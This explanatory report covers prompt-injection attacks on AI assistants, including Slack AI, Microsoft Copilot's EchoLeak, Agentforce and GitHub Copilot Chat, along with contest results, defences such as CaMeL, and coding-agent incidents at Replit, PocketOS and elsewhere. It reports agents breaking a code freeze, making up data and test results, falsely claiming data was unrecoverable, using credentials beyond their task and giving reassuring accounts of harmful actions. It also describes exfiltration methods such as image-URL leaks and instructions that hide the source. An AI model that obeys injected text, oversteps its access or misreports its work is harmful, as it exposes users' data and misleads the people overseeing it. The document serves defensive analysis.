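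Willison saw a security problem because companies were already selling software that joined their own instructions to a customer's text. He proposed the name "prompt injection" because the problem resembled SQL injection, and at first he hoped for a similar fix, in which a program would give the model its instructions and the outside text separately. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted separate inputs and still obeyed commands in the input meant for outside text. Others proposed putting the outside text in quotation marks in a fixed format, or having a second model look for attacks. Readers soon found text that defeated the fixed format, and one wrote an injection that also told the detector to report nothing. By April 2023 Willison thought that separating the inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing kind of model.

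In all these examples the person typing was also the attacker. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that honest users are also at risk when a system fetches text from elsewhere. They called the new attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker leaves commands in material that the system will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a piece of shared code.

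Greshake and colleagues tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, on code-completion tools, and on applications they built with OpenAI's GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and commands on that page influenced its answers even when the user could not see them. In some tests the chatbot then searched for evidence that supported the attacker's claim. A short hidden command could also make a model fetch a longer one from another address, so the attacker needed very little space on the original page.

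The researchers demonstrated these attacks with examples, without real victims, and did not measure how often each one worked. They predicted that an email assistant that could read mail, look up personal data and send messages might pass the data to an attacker and forward the attacker's command to other people's assistants, as a worm would. Newer models resist such commands better, though not reliably.

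### Slack AI

In August 2024 the same technique worked on Slack, a messaging service that companies used every day. Colleagues write there in public channels, open to everyone in the company's workspace, and in private ones. Its assistant, Slack AI, answered questions by searching the messages the person asking was allowed to see. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, by the security firm PromptArmor, showed how an attacker could use the assistant to obtain messages from a private channel without being a member of it.

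In the firm's example, an employee had stored an API key, a credential that lets a program use an online service, in a private channel. The attacker posted a command in a public channel. When the employee asked Slack AI for the key, its search found both messages, and the assistant followed the command and showed a link whose web address contained the key. If the employee clicked the link, the browser sent the key to the attacker's server (Willison, 2024). The command could also be in hidden text, and since 14 August Slack AI had been reading content other than messages.

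According to PromptArmor, Slack first replied that all members of a workspace can search and view messages in public channels. That explained how the attacker's post reached the assistant, but it did not address the private key, which the attacker had no right to see. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its findings. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* describes the attacker as an insider, because the attack required an account in the same workspace. The case counts as a demonstrated attack because nobody reported a victim.

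### Beliefs at the end of 2024

Company rules in these years dealt mainly with what employees typed into chatbots. This concern was reasonable, because providers store what users enter. Dark Reading's *Samsung Engineers Feed Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Sparking Workplace AI Warnings* had presented the Samsung cases as a reason for every large firm to adopt a policy on staff use. South Korea's biggest business groups stayed cautious until 2026, when they began competing to put AI tools on every desk, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea Inc. races to put AI agent on every desk* (2026). A ban on public chatbots could not prevent the larger thefts of 2025 and 2026, in which intruders went through AI services that companies had approved and connected to their own systems.

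EchoLeak, a crafted email that worked on Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, required neither an account inside the company nor a victim who clicked. Slack's case had also suggested that an attacker needed both.

Chatbot mistakes also looked cheap, because Air Canada was ordered to pay only $812 and another chatbot's offer of a car never led to a sale. But Air Canada's chatbot could only promise a refund, whereas the agent on Replit could delete a live database.

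Suppliers did not solve prompt injection with the next generation of models either. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) complained that when OpenAI announced its Atlas browser in October 2025, it mostly left the subject to an older document. The company's head of information security then published a long post about the risk, three years after Goodside's translation test.

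## Hidden instructions in company mail and documents, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security start-up Aim Security, found that one email from outside could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data. Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft office programs, and only a company's own employees can use it. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak and published it on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. The flaw database of Spain's national cyber security institute lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

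### From the email to the attacker's server

Copilot answers a question by searching the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and chats, and adding what it finds to the text that the model processes. Microsoft had trained a filter to recognise prompt injection and keep it away from the model. The researchers phrased their email as a business request to its human recipient, without mentioning an AI system, and the filter let it through. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, blames a shortage of realistic attacks for training such filters. Better examples would not solve the whole problem, because ordinary business mail is full of requests and a filter that stopped them all would block most of it.

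The email then sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. The email touched on many office subjects, so many different questions could bring it up. Once Copilot's search had retrieved it, the stranger's text was in Copilot's input alongside confidential documents. No safeguard worked at this point. Copilot's permission checks limit employees to what they are entitled to see, and this employee was entitled to see both the email and the documents. Press reports called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack, which is correct in that the employee did not have to click anything in the email, but the employee still had to use Copilot.

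Following the email's instructions, the model picked out the most sensitive information in the text it had been given and wrote a web address on the attacker's server with that information attached. A web server can record every address requested from it, so a single request would deliver the data. The attacker could obtain only the information available to Copilot during that conversation, which might include earlier questions, the documents it had fetched, and the names of the user and the organization.

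Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers before the employee saw them, but its filter missed links written in a less common notation. The employee would still have had to click on such a link, so the researchers then had Copilot present the address as a picture, which browsers load without a click.

Microsoft had also given the browser a list of sites from which Copilot's page could load pictures, and the attacker's server was not on it. But the list included a service used by Teams, Microsoft's chat program, that would fetch other addresses on request. The browser requested the picture from the Teams service, which passed the request, with the stolen data, to the attacker's server.

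Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, and this last safeguard was meant to help the employee notice the attack. But the email contained an instruction not to name it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic analysis that draws heavily on Aim's account, compares what the employee would have seen to a broken link or image.

Most of these failures were ordinary software mistakes that a programmer can fix and test, for example by making a link remover recognize another notation or by taking a service off a list. The one failure nobody could fix this way was that the model followed instructions from strangers.

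### What Microsoft fixed

Microsoft took about five months to fix the Copilot flaw, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). It attempted a repair in April 2025, found further problems around the flaw in May, and then completed the fix. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that this was very long for a flaw of its kind, partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

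Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This was an advantage over the time of Slammer, when each owner had to install the patch. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes embedded pictures and the overlooked kind of link from outside material, and that Microsoft reportedly gave companies ways to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any Microsoft customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports the company's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Aim Labs knew of no victims either. In its statement to Goldman, Microsoft did not explain how it had checked, and an attack designed to leave no visible sign would be hard to find afterwards, but nobody has produced evidence of a victim.

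In June 2026, a year after Microsoft's repair, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a new set of three linked flaws in Copilot's search function for companies. The Next Web reports that an attacker could have used them to steal emails, calendar entries and indexed files if an employee clicked a crafted link once. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that look for suspicious websites were unlikely to flag it. Microsoft wrote in its notice that it had already fully mitigated the problem and that users did not need to do anything.

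### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025) considers EchoLeak an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Such data theft becomes possible when one system can access private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta".

The condition is useful because it does not depend on how capable the model is or how the attacker words the instructions. If an assistant reads strangers' mail but cannot see private data, the attacker has nothing to steal. If it can see private data but reads only text written inside the company, an outsider cannot give it instructions. If it reads strangers' mail and can see private data but cannot send anything out, the private text stays on the employee's screen.

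Companies most easily overlook the route by which data can leave. Copilot could send data to strangers just by displaying a picture. A manager reviewing its functions might have missed this, because Copilot could not send email by itself. In two other cases from 2025, attackers could also have used pictures to get data out, both times through an address that the supplier trusted.

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records and a platform, Agentforce, for building AI agents that work on them. A company can put a contact form on its website that saves each entry in Salesforce as a possible customer. Noma Security found that it could write instructions into the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process new entries, the agent also followed those instructions. It looked up customer data and requested a picture from a web address containing that data,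 which sent the data to the server at that address. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the address used a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted sites. The domain's registration had lapsed, and anyone could buy it for about $5.

Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it on 28 July 2025. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce recovered the domain and, by 8 September, had stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. Salesforce described the list as protection for when an injection has already succeeded, and did not claim that its agents would now ignore such instructions.

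GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and discuss code, sent every outside picture through its own relay to prevent data theft. The relay accepted only addresses that GitHub had signed in advance, so an attacker could not have an AI assistant put stolen data in a new picture address. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher got past this protection in June 2025. He obtained a signed address for each letter and symbol beforehand, then had the assistant display the invisible pictures in an order that spelled out the data.

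His instructions were in a comment on a proposed code change. GitHub lets users write comments that do not appear on the page, but its assistant, Copilot Chat, read them anyway. Copilot Chat works with the permissions of whoever is asking, so when a colleague asked it to explain the change, it could also open that colleague's private code. In the test, it revealed the description of an undisclosed security flaw in a private project. GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any pictures and reported the problem fixed as of 14 August 2025.

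None of these accounts names a victim. All three come from companies that sell protection against such attacks and have a reason to make them sound alarming, but in each case the supplier confirmed the flaw by fixing it.

Willison's condition covers only data theft. An attacker who wants an assistant to cancel orders or delete a file does not need access to private data or a way to send it out, because the damage happens inside the company.

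### The 2026 competition

Single demonstrations show that an attack can work but give little evidence of how often it does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that measured how often attacks succeeded against 13 models. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the contest for three weeks with a prize fund of $40,000. AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes helped to design it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded.

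The organizers built 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, finance or health care, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. Each scenario had an innocent user with an ordinary request, one place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action the attacker tried to cause. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email and has to use it to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

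In most scenarios, an attack had to cause the harmful action and stay hidden. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the action, and a language model then scored whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, because the website gave the models random names. The published rates exclude four trial scenarios and cover the other 37.

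All 13 models failed at least some of the time. The table shows five of them, with the rate converted into the average number of attempts per success.

| Model | Developer | Successful attempts | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% | 12 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 4.8% | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.3% | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.0% | 100 |
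| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 200 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 models were also well below most of the others. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper, which is a reason for some caution about its ranking of their companies' products, although the random names made it hard for participants to favour any company. The contest covered only models current at the end of 2025. When the organizers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

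A model's general ability is not a reliable guide to how well it resists hidden instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Across all the models, the link between science scores and resistance was weak and could have been chance. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more.

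Wordings that worked on one product often worked on others too. Those that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A single template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker with a good wording can therefore use it against companies that use different assistants.

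### Why the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message. Participants could read the conversation the agent was working on, and they knew exactly which action they had to make it take, down to details such as the tool's name. Someone attacking a real company would have to guess these things or find them out first. The rates therefore do not predict what share of hostile emails would succeed in an ordinary office.

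Real attackers could do better than these results. Participants had one chance to place their text and could not respond to what the agent did next, as a criminal might over several emails. The averages also include beginners' attempts, although a few skilled participants found most of the attacks.

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if it is tried many times. If an attacker sends an agent 200 different messages, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.995^200). In the contest, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

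### Real attacks and the shortage of victims

People also use hidden instructions outside laboratories and contests. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found them in 17 research papers, where they told AI reviewers to give favourable assessments. Underhill reported on 13 August 2026, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to target AI agents. Such tools would make the technique available to people who could not have worked it out themselves. But they were still in development, and Wang and colleagues found that few recorded incidents with real harm are prompt injections.

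Part of the explanation may be that victims do not notice. In EchoLeak the employee would have seen a normal answer, perhaps with a missing picture. Agent software often records which tools the agent used, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complicated for people to check in practice. A company that later learns a competitor has its price list would have little reason to suspect an email its assistant summarized months before.

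Another reason is that researchers, as far as anyone knows, found these flaws first and told the suppliers privately. Aim's team analysed Copilot for about three months before it found a complete attack path. That is a lot of work for a criminal to put into a flaw that Microsoft could fix for every customer in one day. Stealing an employee's password usually takes less work, and it also works against companies that have no AI assistant.

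Another possible reason for the small number of known victims is that there were few targets. In June 2025, Gruss told Goldman that every large American company he knew was terrified of putting agents into production. Companies have since connected more agents to their systems, so the number of known victims up to 2026 is a poor guide to the number to expect later.

### Training, filters and confirmation

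Developers train models on examples of injected text to teach them to ignore commands in material they were only asked to read. The contest suggests that this training helps a great deal, since one attack in 200 succeeded against the best model and one in 12 against the worst. It does not make models immune, and attacks also succeeded against Meta's SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

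Filters check text going into or coming out of the model. They are cheap to add to an existing product and stop crude attacks, but EchoLeak got through filters in both directions. Published success rates for filters are also misleading, because researchers often test them against a fixed list of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker keeps changing a message until it gets through. Dziemian and colleagues note that such attackers have easily beaten defences whose makers had reported that no attack succeeded.

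A supplier can also require the user's approval before an agent sends a message, makes a payment or deletes something. The user can then stop an injected instruction before it takes effect. This works best when the software itself displays the recipient and the full content, because the attacker may have influenced any description the agent writes. In the contest, attackers regularly got agents to carry out a harmful action and then give the user a reassuring account of their work.

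Approval has other limits. Someone who has approved forty harmless requests in a morning is unlikely to read the next one carefully, and frequent requests reduce the time an assistant saves. Suppliers also have to know which actions need approval, and nobody at Microsoft would have thought to ask employees for permission to display a picture.

### Tracking where data came from

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text separate from internal documents, for example by wrapping it in labels and telling the model not to carry out commands inside them. The model may still follow those commands, so other designs use ordinary software instead of the model to enforce the separation.

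CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. The second reads the emails and documents and extracts the items the program needs, such as a date or an address, but cannot use any tools. An instruction hidden in an email can mislead the second model but cannot add a step to the program.

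An attacker's email could still supply a false item. For example, a sales clerk might ask the assistant to send the new price list to the address in a hotel's latest email, not knowing that an attacker wrote it. The assistant would follow the steps the clerk wanted but use the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore also records where each item came from and who may see it. Before each tool runs, the software compares those records with the company's rules. If the rules allow price lists to go only to addresses already in the customer database, the software blocks the email or asks the clerk.

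Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in office work, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system without its protections. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL also made the models process nearly three times as much text, which makes each task more expensive.

The lost tasks include some that people particularly want an assistant to do, such as "do whatever the accountant's email asks", which cannot become a list of steps before a model has read the email. The company also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and employees will get a stream of approval requests if the rules are too strict. An attacker's email can still make a summary false, because that requires no forbidden action. CaMeL's guarantee applies only to the actions its rules cover, but that is much more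 than a filter can offer.

### Building for an injection that succeeds

In his post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that prompt injection can be completely fixed, and he describes a language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. A language model has no reliable way to make that check, because its only evidence is text that an attacker can write. He therefore advises companies to treat prompt injection as a risk to reduce, not a flaw that a future patch will remove. He thinks a language model may be a poor choice for a system that could not tolerate the remaining risk.

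Gruss is more hopeful about the long run. He told Goldman that a lasting solution would require redesigning agents to separate trusted instructions more clearly from untrusted data, either in the models or in the software around them. He pointed to active research on both approaches. The two views differ on what models may be able to do in the future, but for a company buying an assistant now, both support David C's advice to plan for the worst an attacker could do with the assistant's tools.

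Salesforce's address list and GitHub's ban on pictures follow this approach. Neither depends on the model recognising an attack, and a tester can check both. They can still have gaps, as the lapsed domain showed, so a company with data it especially wants to protect does better to keep that data away from strangers' text altogether. Zhu and Cai similarly recommend that a company let any agent do more only once it has evidence that it can trace where information came from, limit the agent's authority, detect failures and recover from them safely. They offer this as a principle and do not claim to have measured its effect.

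For the restaurant-equipment wholesaler, this would mean using two assistants instead of one. The first would read mail from strangers and draft replies, without access to the customer database or the contracts. The second would look up customers and prices for staff and would never receive outside messages. An employee would copy the few details each reply needs from the second assistant to the first, which is some of the work the wholesaler had bought the assistant to avoid. But a hidden instruction in an email could then spoil a draft without reaching the customer list.

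## AI agents that deleted or exposed their own company's data, 2025 to 2026

An AI assistant that never reads strangers' mail can still harm a company through mistakes in its ordinary work. The best-documented mistakes come from coding agents, which write software, run commands and often hold credentials for the software's databases. Nobody was trying to misuse the agents in these cases, and the person who lost data was usually the one who had set the task.

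### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people building software companies. In July 2025 he tried vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. He was building a front end for a database of business contacts on Replit, which provides the agent and hosts the program and its database. Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, and in three and a half days he spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

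On the eighth day, Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding faults by making up data and reports, and that it had misreported a test result. He declared a "code and action freeze", which barred the agent from changing anything. A file of standing instructions also forbade changes without his explicit permission. According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings directly after his complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so he may have been referring to warnings about making up data instead.

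The freeze was only a written instruction. SaaStr writes that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent could still run every command it could run before.

The company also had no separate copy of the data for testing. Lemkin's team had never imagined that the preview and live versions of the app used the same database. Replit's later announcement of a fix, quoted by PulseAugur, confirms that its apps had until then used one database for both development and live customer data.

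On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the database was empty. It had held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* comes closest to naming the command that deleted the data. According to the agent's messages, it ran a "push" without permission after some database queries returned nothing, because it assumed this would be safe. Commands with that name usually change a database's structure to match the one described in the program's code, and they can delete tables that don't fit.

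Most press reports also repeated the agent's explanation of its behaviour. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the severity of the damage at 95 out of 100. These messages are weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked for a reason produces a plausible one, and its training text contains many human apologies. Nobody observed any panic, but the agent may have listed its commands correctly, since they were probably still in the text it was processing.

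The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of the data. Analytics India Magazine reported the loss as irreversible. On 19 July Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The agent's false claim could have done more harm than the deletion. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation had described a rollback that included database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent answered without access to the documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would challenge such a claim in future.

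On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" and wrote that this should never have been possible. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into what had happened. He also announced separate databases for development and live use. He did not confirm the agent's account of its motives.

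Several retellings exaggerated the case. NDTV wrote that the agent had deleted an entire code base, although it had deleted data. A *Fast Company* article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* states that it was not a catastrophic software failure and that Replit recovered the data. Lemkin wrote on 18 July that he would never trust Replit again, but he was using it the next day. On 20 July he tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

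### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

On the night of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the entire live system behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, whose free courses have taught more than 100,000 people to work with data. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using the agent and describes how it happened in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

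Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with Terraform, a tool that builds servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a list of everything it has built, called the state file, and compares the description with that list to work out what to create or remove. The course platform already ran on Terraform. Claude advised him to keep the new site in a separate setup, but he put both in one to save $5 to $10 a month.

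Grigorev had recently changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the live system as if it didn't exist and began building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items and stopped the process. He then asked Claude to find and delete only the duplicates, and Claude began removing them one by one through AWS's own commands.

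Meanwhile Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two. He did not notice that Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. Claude then wrote that it would be cleaner to remove the duplicates with Terraform's destroy command, since Terraform had created them. Grigorev thought this logical and let it continue. But the destroy command removes whatever the state file lists, and the file now listed the course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

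Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake alone had only produced duplicates. Restoring the missing file during the clean-up put the live system at risk. A person reading the destroy plan would have seen that it included the course database.

The same request to AWS also deleted the automatic backups. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a copy that was not visible in his account. It restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in the table of answers alone. Grigorev calls the incident his fault. He was not a beginner with Terraform, which he teaches in his own courses, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

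### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that sells software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the test environment when a credential did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

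The agent needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway did not limit tokens by purpose, so it could also delete storage in the live system. The agent sent a single request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. When Crane questioned it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

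Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were lost too. The newest copy PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Accounts differ on which credential the agent used, but it was a Railway token, and the agent made one deletion without ever searching for the backups. Crane and Railway both support this version, and they had little reason to agree on a false one, since Crane blamed Railway harshly. Railway's account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, describes a long-lived token on disk and a call to Railway's own interface. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes instead that the agent found an AWS key, used it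 to reach the database, and then looked for the backups and deleted those too. Smith's article appeared in September and draws on an interview with the head of AppViewX, which sells protection for credentials such as AWS keys.

Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database after Crane's post and that the customer has all its data back. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, puts the recovery two days after the deletion. Many people still quote Crane's line that three months of reservations were gone.

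Railway, the hosting company, already had a safeguard that would have prevented the emergency. Users who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but requests that programs sent through the older interface took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since extended the delay to that interface.

### Mistaking live data for a copy

In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the database of a personal web project and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. He described the result on Reddit, and Antipov (2026) retells his account for the Russian site SecurityLab in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

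The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages database structure. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma can use a shadow database, a throwaway copy that it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved history of changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries on software tools. The saved history was also out of date and lacked the tables for blog posts and API keys, so Prisma did not recreate those two even as empty tables.

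The agent stopped within about ten minutes and reported to the developer that it had destroyed the database. Part of the data was recovered from backups and other sources. This was one person's project, not a company's, and the account comes from his own post. But Prisma does work as he describes, and a company that gives an agent the same access faces the same danger.

A still larger deletion in September 2026 also began with a test copy. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer asked Claude Code to repair a collection of software for analysing stock options, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Claude Code divided the work into 11 jobs. Ten went smoothly, and the last had to clear out an old test folder and build a new one.

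The old folder contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to another place on the disk instead of holding files. These led back to the live files. The clean-up treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the files it found through them. It removed about 55,550 files in just over 100 seconds. About 7,300 of those were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live.

The project used Git, a program that stores past versions of files, but the clean-up had also destroyed those stored copies. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. The only source for this case is a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so nobody can check the numbers independently.

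The instruction to leave the originals alone did not help because, going by the folder names, the agent was following it. Unlike Lemkin's agent, which disobeyed an order, this one did not recognize that it was working on the live files. A clearer instruction would not have prevented that kind of mistake.

| Case | Agent's task | Why live data was lost | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Building an app, with a freeze in force | Development and live use shared one database | The data, through rollback |
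| DataTalks.Club | Removing duplicate cloud resources | An old state file listed the live system | Everything, after 24 hours |
| PocketOS | Routine work in the test environment | A token for web addresses could delete any volume | Everything, after two days |
| Personal project, Opus 5 | Repairing the database's structure | The agent named the live database as the throwaway copy | Part of the data |
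| 48,218 files | Rebuilding a test folder | Links in the folder led to live files | No recovery reported |

### Passwords and screenshots

An agent can also expose data without deleting anything. In November 2026 TechRadar published two cases that the security company NordLayer had found with its monitoring product. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a quality assurance engineer who asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes to a program. According to the project's instructions, the access token the assistant needed was in a configuration file, which also held passwords for production systems and credentials for the personnel system and a business reporting service.

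The assistant read the whole file each time, which sent the passwords in it to the outside AI service that ran its model. This happened in 10 sessions over three weeks. When the assistant later worked in a fresh copy of the project without the file, it listed all the settings stored in the computer's environment and exposed more passwords. It then wrote that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

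Samsung's engineers knew what they were pasting into ChatGPT, but this engineer only asked for a review of some code. The passwords were sent too because they were in the same file as something the assistant needed. TechRadar reports no misuse of them. NordLayer does not name the company, so outsiders cannot check its account, and it sells the kind of monitoring that found the leak. Still, a leak like this requires nothing unusual, since programmers often keep several credentials in one file.

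In NordLayer's second case, an employee wanted pages from the company's internal documentation. The company had connected its assistant to the documentation through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI agents to tools and data sources, but this connection did not allow access to the pages. The employee asked whether a new API token would offer another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. Because the employee suggested the workaround, the person got around the rule as much as the agent did.

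Data can also leak inside a company. The head of AppViewX told Smith about an agent asked to create a sample database for testing. It found a key to a remote server, copied real production data, including personal information, and put it where everyone on the team could see it. He did not name the company, and Smith's article contains errors about PocketOS, so this account may also be inaccurate.

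Coding agents using employees' own accounts uploaded the internal screenshots in Wang and colleagues' collection to public code repositories, the online folders where programmers share their work. A hosting service cannot distinguish such an upload from one the employee intended, because the account is genuine and has permission to publish. Deleting the screenshot afterwards does not undo the exposure if someone has already copied it.

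### When the company denies it

Reports that blame an agent are not always right. The broadcaster of a Swedish television show attributed the loss of a season to human error, though headlines in October 2026 blamed an agent. The broadcaster is best placed to know, and there is no evidence against its finding, so the case does not belong among the agent deletions.

Amazon likewise disputed press reports that its AI coding tool had caused an outage. This case is harder to settle without Amazon's records, which would show what happened. Amazon has an interest in clearing a tool it sells, but it can see those records, while the press relied on accounts from others.

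Such disputes can also be partly about wording. If an employee gives an agent too much access and the agent deletes something, a company can truthfully call it a person's permission error while a newspaper truthfully reports that an agent deleted the data. Grigorev's account supports both descriptions. It is more useful to ask what command ran, what started it, and whose credentials it used. Crane and Railway answered all three questions, so outsiders can settle the argument about the token.

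### Poor practice or a new kind of failure

Many programmers see nothing new in these stories. According to TechRadar, Reddit users discussing the 48,218 files thought the developer had ignored basic practice, above all by keeping no copy of the project elsewhere. Every other case has a similar gap. Lemkin built on a single database, Grigorev mixed two projects and kept an essential file on one laptop, and Crane's backups were in the same place as the data.

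People made such mistakes long before they had AI agents. In January 2017 an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab deleted files from the live database, believing he was working on a copy, and several of the company's backup methods then turned out not to work. One view is that an agent is another careless user, and poses little danger to a company that is prepared for careless users.

The objection explains the size of the losses well. Agents with the same faults would have caused only an inconvenience at a company with separate test data, limited tokens and backups stored elsewhere. Claude had even advised Grigorev against the shared setup, so in that respect the agent's judgement was better than its user's.

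It explains less well why the agents got as far as they did. Vakaris Noreika, a security expert at NordLayer, told TechRadar that controls cover only the cases someone foresaw, and that agents do not know a company's rules because nobody trained them as employees. He added that agents do not retain rules between sessions and sometimes ignore even specific instructions. His employer profits from this argument, but the cases support much of it.

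When the agent at PocketOS had the wrong password for a test system, it searched unrelated files for another credential and used it on a guess. An employee would probably have asked a colleague. Crane had left the token in one of those files because he thought it could only change web addresses, and for months or years no employee had reason to try anything else with it. Some weak permissions had been harmless only because the people who had them did not test their limits.

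Speed also matters because an agent shortens the time before a destroy command, when a person would read an error message, look something up, hesitate, or go home and continue the next day. The command itself takes equally long whoever starts it. Grigorev was watching and still had only a line or two of plausible text on which to decide whether to intervene.

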